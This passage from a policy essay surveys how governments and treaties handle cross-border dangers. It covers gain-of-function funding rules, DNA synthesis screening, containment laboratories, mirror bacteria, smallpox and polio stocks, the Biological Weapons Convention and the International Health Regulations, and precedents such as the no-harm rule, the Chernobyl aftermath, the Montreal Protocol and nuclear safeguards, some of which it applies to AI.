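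That dispute became public in 2011, when teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, both with American funding, produced bird-flu viruses that could pass between ferrets through the air. The Dutch government made the Rotterdam team apply for an export licence before publishing. The United States paused funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014 and resumed it in 2017 with an extra review. Both governments used powers they already had, but neither power would have restrained a laboratory that had its own money and a government that didn't object.

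The current American rules began with an executive order of 5 May 2025, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). In it, President Trump warned that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause widespread deaths if left unrestricted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, he signed it one day before a 2024 policy, for which universities had already prepared, was due to take effect. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement came almost eleven months after that deadline.

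The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 28 July, bars federal agencies from funding work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could do serious harm to society. These outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, weakening a vaccine's protection against it, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Earlier federal rules covered a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, but the new policy applies to any biological agent and considers the possible consequences of the research. A single independent body will review proposals that might lead to one of the seven outcomes. If scientists fail to recognise and report such work,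 the government can withdraw their grants and bar them from new ones for up to five years.

The policy gives agencies 180 days, or into January 2027, to write their own guidance. However, Cobb gives the period as 120 days, and CIDRAP reported a planned start in mid-November. The suspension that began in 2025 continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

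The policy states that such research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but according to a footnote, stopping all American organisations from doing it would take new legislation. A university that receives federal money for the life sciences must report its privately funded gain-of-function work to the government once a year. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though it may find it harder to win grants later if it does not.

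The policy extends American rules abroad through funding. A foreign laboratory that wants American money must meet American safety standards, and laboratories in "countries of concern" cannot receive the money at all. But a laboratory in China that receives no American grant is not bound by those standards, so denying it money also removes American influence over it.

Some scientists who want tighter controls doubt that the policy will work as written. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist and longtime advocate of stricter oversight, told reporters that it could prove both too loose and too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on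 research into detecting and treating disease. Tuberculosis is an odd priority for a policy about catastrophe, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The policy can halt a grant-funded tuberculosis project while a privately funded company faces no equivalent ban on much riskier work.

The 2021 Global Health Security Index found that 94 per cent of the 195 countries it compared, all but about a dozen, had no national oversight of dual-use research, meaning research that could serve either peaceful or harmful ends.

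### Ordering the DNA

Many biologists buy custom-made DNA from companies. This gives governments a second place to intervene, because the supplier can check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to order it.

Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA before any government told them to. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists showed how the technology could be misused when they made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and private developers had written screening software by the middle of the decade. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster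 Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes the consortium as a response to the lack of government guidance. The consortium works across borders without a treaty, but no company has to join.

Voluntary screening puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because a firm that skips the checks can charge less. This helps explain why companies might ask for regulation. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole US market, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. In June 2026 researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

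The White House partly addressed this problem on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in Trump's order. Under its new policy, anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers previously vouched for themselves, but NIST will now test both them and the tools. The policy also requires benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

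The full policy takes effect in October 2027. Its penalties are serious, since one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But NTI points out that the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies and individuals that take no federal money, that a later president can rewrite it, and that NIST's work depends on funding from Congress. A bipartisan bill in each chamber of Congress would extend screening to the private market.

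Other large jurisdictions are at different stages.

| Jurisdiction | Main measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding and, through them, their suppliers |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers and equipment makers across the Union, once it becomes law |
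| United Kingdom | Government screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since compliance is voluntary |
| China | Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021 | Laboratories and buyers of listed equipment and agents, with no specific duty on DNA suppliers to screen orders |

The Commission's proposal, published by the Council of the EU, describes national screening rules in Europe as "divergent or absent". The Act would create common screening and reporting duties for high-risk products and benchtop machines, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Health ministers first debated it on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The Act is the only one of these measures that would come from a supranational authority. EU governments usually pass such laws by a qualified majority, so a country that voted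 against the Act would still have to apply it.

American screening rules may spread to other countries without a supranational authority. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell in the United States, through economic incentive rather than diplomacy. This should work on large exporters, but it gives suppliers that sell only in their home country, or only to private buyers, no reason to screen.

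Even the campaigners do not expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work against pandemics. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, exactly meeting both targets would mean that about 72 per cent of all suppliers caught a dangerous order. The foundation therefore also wants governments and companies to avoid revealing which suppliers are weak. This is a sensible precaution, but in asking for it the foundation accepts that the weakest-link problem will remain for some years.

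### Containing the organism

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, often those with no vaccine or treatment, work at biosafety level 4, the highest of four containment levels. In 2023 Global BioLabs, a mapping project run from King's College London and George Mason University, counted 51 of these laboratories operating in 27 countries and another 18 planned or under construction. In 2021 the same researchers found that about three-quarters of the laboratories were in cities. Of the 23 countries then on their map, only Australia, Canada and the United States had national policies for overseeing dual-use research.

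No international body licenses level-four laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, or has a general right to inspect them. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a biosafety manual, and each government decides how much of it to make compulsory. Level-three laboratories, which handle pathogens such as those that cause tuberculosis and SARS, are far more numerous, and no complete public register of them exists.

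Rules can be uneven even within one country. In the United States, federal law requires anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on an official list to register and accept inspections, whoever funds the work. For much other research, the main safety rules are guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of its current and proposed rules, these guidelines are a condition of its grants and apply only to institutions it supports.

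The guidelines are nearly fifty years old and deal with genetically modified material. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified organisms that cause human disease. Institutions would have to report any infection that staff caught or may have caught in the laboratory, any release that could endanger the community, and every incident at the two highest levels. The public could comment until 19 October. The policy would cover many more organisms, but it would still bind only institutions that NIH supports.

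### Mirror life

Scientists limited their own work on mirror bacteria, which are still hypothetical, before any government acted. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

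In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in the journal *Science* that researchers not try to create a mirror bacterium, and that funders not pay them to, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules and might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and persist in the environment, where nobody could remove it. They thought that building one was at least ten years away.

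Some of the signatories were giving up their own ambitions, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards a mirror cell. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should make mirror organisms. They found it much harder to agree on which earlier steps to restrict, because individual mirror molecules are harmless and may work as long-lasting medicines.

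No government had banned research on creating mirror organisms by law when Huxiu reported on it in September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether any should. But a footnote in the U.S. Government policy of July 2026 lists creating them as an example of work that federal money may not support. That policy came 19 months after 38 scientists started the norm against creating them.

Conditions favoured restraint because few laboratories had the skills, the work was far from complete, no company or army was counting on the result, and the people involved wanted to remain in good standing with their colleagues and funders. Not every scientist cares enough about that standing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos that would become babies, although researchers had widely agreed that it was too early to do so. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three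 years in prison, but only after the children had been born. A prison sentence for releasing a mirror bacterium would also come too late to protect anyone.

### Smallpox and polio

The smallpox virus, which no longer circulates, is under the strictest international control of any pathogen. After the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their stocks or handed them over. Since then, only two laboratories have been allowed to keep the virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at the Vector institute near Novosibirsk, Russia. A WHO committee reviews every proposed experiment with the live virus, and WHO teams inspect safety at both sites, normally every two years. No other laboratory may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome.

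The arrangement depends on the consent of the two owners. The Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, has repeatedly discussed destroying both stocks, but it has never had a way to force the owners to comply. It also cannot find undeclared stocks. In 2014, staff clearing out a government storeroom in Bethesda, Maryland, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, some of it still viable. American officials destroyed them the next year in front of WHO observers.

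The United States has since left the organisation. Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later with American dues still unpaid. The organisation inspects the world's two authorised smallpox stocks, one of which is in the United States.

Polio is harder to contain because many more laboratories have had reason to keep it. Two of the three wild types are extinct in nature, but vaccine makers and researchers still need samples. Under a WHO plan, a government must either ensure that a laboratory destroys these samples or designate it as an essential facility. A national authority then audits the facility against common standards, and a global commission reviews the audit before endorsing a certificate. A few dozen facilities in about twenty countries have entered this process, which has moved slowly. Laboratories may also have poliovirus without knowing it,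 in old stool or sewage samples collected to study something else.

Extinct types of poliovirus have escaped even from monitored facilities. In 2014 a vaccine plant in Belgium accidentally released 45 litres of concentrated poliovirus into the sewers. In 2017 a spill at a Dutch vaccine plant infected a worker. Most people in both countries are vaccinated, and neither accident led to an outbreak.

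### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits almost 190 member states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. States may not hold biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful uses such as making vaccines. Because this definition depends on purpose, it covers engineered pathogens without any amendment, including organisms that nobody had imagined when states signed the treaty in 1972.

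The same wording makes it hard to check whether members comply with the treaty. A fermentation tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector who finds one learns little about its owner's intentions. The convention has no inspectors and only a few permanent staff. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many do not. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack, but investigators need the host country's permission to enter.

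Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make a large secret programme riskier to run. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the convention and then built the largest known biological weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people. Regular visits would have made a programme that size difficult to hide, but they would not do the same for a small team with ordinary equipment.

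In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to consider verification again. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software could help analysts search trade records, publications and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme, but it could not get inspectors into a laboratory if a government refused them entry.

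### Raising the alarm

If an organism escapes, other countries depend on hearing about it quickly. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states and territories, require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. The WHO can also act on reports from doctors or journalists and ask the government to verify them. After consulting a committee of experts, its director-general can declare an emergency even if the country where it began objects. This supranational power is small, because the advice that follows the declaration, on matters such as travel, is not binding.

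Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. The changes, which took effect in September 2025, added a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency, required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules, and set up a committee to help countries do so. The committee cannot punish countries that break the rules. Amendments bind every party that does not reject them in time, and the United States rejected these in July 2025.

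The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, goes further on prevention. No country voted against it and eleven abstained; the United States did not take part. Parties would have to manage biological risks in laboratories more strictly, but each would do so under its own law. The agreement states that the WHO has no authority to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or changes in national law.

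The agreement also depends on an unfinished annex, which is meant to set out how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. Manufacturers that took part would make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during an emergency, at least half of that as donations. Poorer countries want this promise to be firm before they hand over samples, while countries with large drug industries worry about imposing too much on their companies. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Health Assembly adopts the annex, which it set a target of doing by May 2026. After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

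### Does scarcity explain the difference?

Smallpox and synthetic DNA suggest that international control is strong where the dangerous material is scarce and its location is known, and weak where the knowledge and equipment are widespread. The other cases fit this pattern less well.

| What needs controlling | Where it is | Strongest international check |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Two authorised laboratories | WHO inspections and review of experiments |
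| Extinct types of poliovirus | A few dozen designated facilities, and an unknown number of old samples | National audits that a global commission reviews |
| Maximum-containment laboratories | 51 known sites in 27 countries | Voluntary guidance |
| Synthetic DNA | Suppliers in many countries, and benchtop machines | An industry consortium and the pull of American purchasing rules |
| Biological weapons programmes | Unknown | A ban without routine inspections |
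| Mirror bacteria | Nowhere yet | Agreement among scientists |

Maximum-containment laboratories are the clearest exception, because there are only 51 and their addresses are public. An inspectorate could visit them all in a year, but no government has to admit one, so inspection would depend on each government's consent. Governments agreed to give up their smallpox stocks after the disease was eradicated, when the virus had little remaining use to most of them. Maximum-containment laboratories still bring prestige and commercial research and help countries prepare for biological attack, and their owners may not want foreign inspectors inside.

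A scarce pathogen can also become easier to obtain. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Smallpox could therefore conceivably come from somewhere other than the two guarded freezers, and the limit on holding its genome depends on suppliers and national laws to enforce it. AI systems that help with biology could give more people the necessary knowledge.

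No agency could watch every biologist, so a global inspectorate would leave much of the danger untouched. But DNA suppliers and synthesiser makers are much easier to keep track of, and common rules for them would not require a world authority. Current rules mainly lack an obligation that covers every supplier, in every country and for every customer.

### Harm so far

Accidents and secret programmes have killed people, mostly close to the laboratory. The last person known to have died of smallpox was Janet Parker, a photographer in Birmingham, England, who caught it in 1978. She worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, and it spread to others,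 including one researcher's mother, who died. Weak international rules contributed most clearly at Sverdlovsk, where the plant belonged to a programme that the Soviet Union had promised not to have.

In 1977, an influenza strain that had been absent for two decades reappeared and spread around the world. Its genes closely matched those of viruses from the 1950s, as if it had been frozen since then, and many virologists suspect that a vaccine trial or laboratory accident released it. Estimates of the deaths run to hundreds of thousands. Nobody had engineered the virus, but it probably killed people far away who had no connection with whoever had stored it.

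Covid-19 would be a far larger example if it came from a laboratory, which remains disputed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a fact sheet on the May 2025 order, says that laboratory incidents probably caused both Covid-19 and the 1977 influenza. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* calls the Covid-19 claim unsupported in its headline. A WHO expert group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident.

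No confirmed epidemic has come from an engineered pathogen, and no known outbreak began with an order of synthetic DNA, so the gaps in the rules on both have so far created risk but caused no recorded deaths. The gap in the rules on disclosure has already done damage by keeping open the question of how Covid-19 began. The WHO group asked China for genetic sequences from early patients and for information about safety at laboratories in Wuhan. China did not provide them, and the WHO had no power to make it.

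## Which arrangements between countries have contained cross-border dangers?

Governments have been protecting themselves from dangers in other countries for at least a century, including pathogens, poisonous fumes, radioactive fallout, chemicals that thin the ozone layer and the spread of nuclear weapons. Their arrangements range from a general duty of care, which each state carries out as it sees fit, to a failed 1946 plan for a world authority that would have controlled every uranium mine.

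### The no-harm rule

The no-harm rule grew out of a dispute over the smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about ten miles north of the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington state. In 1931 a joint commission put the damage at $350,000, which Canada agreed to pay. The fumes continued, so the two governments sent the case to a tribunal, which ruled in 1938 and 1941. It held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that sends fumes into another state and causes serious, clearly proven injury there. According to the encyclopedia entry *Trail Smelter Arbitration*, no earlier decision had recognised a state's liability for such damage unless a treaty obliged the state to prevent it.

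The tribunal also limited the smelter's emissions and made the company monitor them. This dispute was easier to settle than most because the fumes came from one known factory, farmers could measure their losses, and both governments had agreed to accept the result. Each government also had a reason to want a moderate rule. Smoke from Detroit blew into Ontario, so Canada could have used a strict rule against American factories.

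The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that the rule requires a state to do its best to minimise the risk, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. The state must pass suitable laws, enforce them and keep looking for activities that have become dangerous. For example, a safe reservoir may become unsafe after an earthquake.

Weak domestic law does not excuse a government that fails to prevent harm to other countries. The Commission cites an arbitration over the *Alabama*, a warship that a British shipyard built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain said that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted care in proportion to what was at stake. The tribunal leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend laws that were too weak. By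 the same reasoning, a government could not excuse itself after a laboratory leak by saying that it had no legal power to inspect the laboratory.

In practice the rule usually takes effect after the damage. In 1986 a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel washed pesticides into the Rhine and killed fish far downstream. The Swiss government then acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough. The Commission's articles would require states to assess risks and consult their neighbours before a dangerous project begins, but states have not turned the articles into a treaty. According to a United Nations introduction to the articles, the law of state responsibility also does not cover harm from accidents that happen even though a government took every reasonable precaution. The Commission wrote separate principles in 2006 on who should bear the loss, but these are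 not binding either.

The rule's reach grew in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice applied it to climate change in an advisory opinion. The court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another, and not a worldwide process with many contributors. It called the duty "one of conduct and not one of result", but said that the standard of care for the climate was stringent and that richer and more capable states had to do more. It also found that states have a duty to co-operate, because uncoordinated efforts might achieve little. The judges were unanimous, according to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They held that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, so a country doesn't have to show that it suffered more than others before it can object.

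A state can object to another state's conduct more easily than it can win a case at the International Court of Justice. The court's advisory opinions are not binding, and it can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts that jurisdiction in general, so a state harmed by an American or Chinese technology usually could not bring a claim there.

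### Applying the rule to AI

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that harmful AI systems would not stay within one jurisdiction, whatever laws each country chose. Several lawyers argue that existing international law gives governments duties towards people abroad. An article in Just Security, an online law and security journal, says that states "arguably" have to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. This duty would protect foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign governments. Truby, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, uses the same duty to argue for a coordinated emergency plan before a crisis. Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, and Walton call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’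 Wakeup Call* (2026), citing technology leaders' own warnings about it.

The climate opinion helps this argument by extending the duty to global harms, but part of its reasoning doesn't apply to AI. The court demanded stringent care because the risk to the climate was "indisputably established", whereas informed people still disagree widely about the risk from AI. The Commission's articles are also hard to apply here, because they cover only harm that follows physically from an activity. If a criminal abroad uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the harm comes through software and another person's choice. A court might still find that the country where the model was built had been careless, but it would have to stretch rules written with factories and dams in mind.

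Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that national liability law cannot adequately handle harm from AI that companies build in one country, adapt in another and sell in a third. In one of her examples, a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court may be able to hold the firm responsible, but the American company's share of the blame is unsettled.

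Tran looks for solutions in compensation schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents and environmental damage. Several of these use strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove anyone was careless, or pooled funds, which pay even if the company responsible cannot. She doesn't propose a particular institution, because she thinks rivalry over AI makes agreement on binding liability unlikely.

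Liability schemes can fall far short of the damage, as they have for nuclear accidents. A 1997 protocol to the main worldwide convention on nuclear liability raised the minimum that an operator's country must make available after an accident to roughly $400 million. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed 10 trillion yen, more than a hundred times as much. Liability can still make companies more careful about accidents they could afford to pay for. It adds much less protection against disasters that would bankrupt them, and it cannot compensate the people killed.

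### Nuclear safety after Chernobyl

Nuclear power is a good counterexample to the argument for supranational control. A reactor accident can harm people in distant countries, yet each country licenses and inspects its own reactors.

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. The first sign to reach other countries was contamination in Sweden, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*. The United Nations' *The persistent legacy of the Chernobyl disaster* reports that nearly 8.4 million people in what are now Belarus, Ukraine and Russia were exposed to radiation. Researchers at the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated in 2006 that the fallout might cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a wide margin of error. The fallout also kept some British hill farmers from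 selling sheep freely until 2012.

These people received no compensation under the no-harm rule. Lawyers interviewed that May thought other countries had little chance of recovering damages (*Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, Los Angeles Times). The Soviet Union had not joined the conventions on nuclear liability, and no government brought a formal claim against it.

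Within six months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had negotiated one convention on early warning of nuclear accidents and another on emergency help (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). They added a protocol linking the two existing liability systems in 1988 and a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves each state responsible for its own reactors. Every three years, members write reports on their safety measures and question one another about them at a meeting. The convention does not impose compulsory inspections or penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed owners of old reactors to upgrade them. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and in 2015 members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

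Money and the prospect of European Union membership achieved more than the convention did. Before admitting Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, the EU made them promise to close their riskiest Soviet-designed reactors, and it then helped pay for the closures. Western governments also gave Ukraine money and loans linked to closing the last working reactor at Chernobyl, which shut in 2000. Dozens of donors later paid about €1.5 billion for a steel shelter over the ruined reactor. These arrangements are close to Coase's idea of paying a neighbour to be careful. They were possible because there were only a few such plants, everyone knew where they were, and rich countries lay downwind.

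Reactor operators have their own reason to watch one another. An accident at one plant can turn voters against all of them, as happened in Germany, where the government decided after Fukushima to close every reactor. In 1989, without a treaty, operators founded a worldwide association whose members send engineers to review each other's plants. The reviews are confidential, which makes operators franker but prevents the public from checking the results.

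Nuclear reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents at the top of the international severity scale. At that rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, the 440 or so reactors now running would produce another about every 23 years. Newer designs should do better, but a system that allowed a catastrophe every few decades would be unacceptable if each one could kill a billion people. Countries have tolerated national control of reactors partly because the world could survive even the worst accident so far.

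The harm is also concentrated near the plant. Chernobyl's worst contamination fell inside the Soviet Union, and Fukushima's fell on Japan and the sea beside it. As in the earlier example about precautions, the host country has a selfish reason to pay for safety because it bears well over 10 per cent of the expected damage. A country that released a pandemic virus, however, might suffer only a small share of the deaths. Chernobyl refutes the claim that every technology able to kill at a distance needs a supranational regulator, but it is weak evidence that national regulators would be enough for a pathogen or for an AI system equally dangerous everywhere.

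### The ozone treaty

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A kilogram released in Argentina does the same harm as one released in Japan, so CFCs were an additive problem, like carbon emissions.

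The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Members later tightened it, requiring rich countries to stop almost all use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. All 198 eligible parties have since joined. *Lessons for COP30*, though otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties, credits the protocol with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. In 2022 a United Nations scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

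Trade limits gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, then stopped exporting to them, and later restricted imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore couldn't profit by selling CFCs to members, and it risked losing its supply. The penalty for staying out grew as more countries joined, because fewer non-members were left to trade with.

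Payments brought in the poorer countries. China and India held out until 1990, when members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries also received an extra ten years to comply. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects. That is a small sum for a global problem, and it bought the participation of two countries whose growing demand for refrigerators could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts.

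The treaty also made economic sense. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that acting alone would still bring the country well over $1 trillion in benefits. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes. The United States was therefore like the large country in the earlier example.

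Enforcement relied on measurement as well as trade. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Using measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. They didn't need inspectors inside China because the wind carried the gas to the stations. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

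The protocol also contains a small supranational power. A two-thirds vote of the members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, if the majority includes most developing and most developed members. The decision binds even those who voted against it. In practice, members have made these decisions by consensus. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

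An arrangement like the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases could work for a danger that depends on a traded product with few makers. It would be harder where there is no safe substitute. Refrigerator makers could switch to another gas and keep selling refrigerators, but a developer told to give up its most capable AI system might have nothing comparable to sell. Other countries can detect illegal production of ozone-depleting gases by measuring the atmosphere, but they could not detect a gram of an illegal virus that way.

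### Inspectors for nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep them, though they promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and in return receive access to civilian nuclear technology. They must also let the IAEA check that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs.

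The checking works like an audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors count and weigh samples, read the operating records, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect a loss within about a month if the material is ready for use.

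Auditing declared material cannot uncover secret factories. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in apparently good standing, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to the ones they had been visiting. The agency responded with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access and lets them take environmental samples that can reveal tiny particles of enriched uranium. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but adopting it is voluntary.

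The treaty has worked very unevenly for states that wanted a bomb.

| Country | Relation to the treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Israel | Never joined | All three acquired nuclear weapons |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | It had already dismantled six bombs, and inspectors then checked its account |
| Iraq | Member throughout | It ran a secret programme, which inspectors dismantled after its defeat in 1991 |
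| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | It tested its first bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | Member throughout | It gave up a secret programme in 2003, after talks with Britain and the United States |

Inspection worked in North Korea, but enforcement failed. By 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had found discrepancies in the country's plutonium declarations. The agency reported this to the Security Council, the only body that could compel North Korea to comply, but China opposed sanctions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state can therefore build up its civilian nuclear industry as a member and then withdraw.

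Iran's case shows another weakness, because military attacks left inspectors knowing much less about its nuclear programme. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended co-operation with the inspectors. Their work had given the world detailed knowledge of the programme, but they now lost track of uranium that Iran had enriched close to weapons grade.

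Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fully explain this. The United States protected allies that might otherwise have wanted bombs, and it pressed Taiwan and South Korea to end their programmes. After India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 test, exporting countries began to coordinate their controls on nuclear equipment. Countries may also have joined the treaty because they had no interest in weapons. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb.

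Nuclear inspectors have a large advantage over anyone monitoring biology, because making bomb material requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant, or halls full of centrifuges, which are expensive and difficult to hide. Proposals for a similar agency for AI assume that large datacentres are equally difficult to hide.

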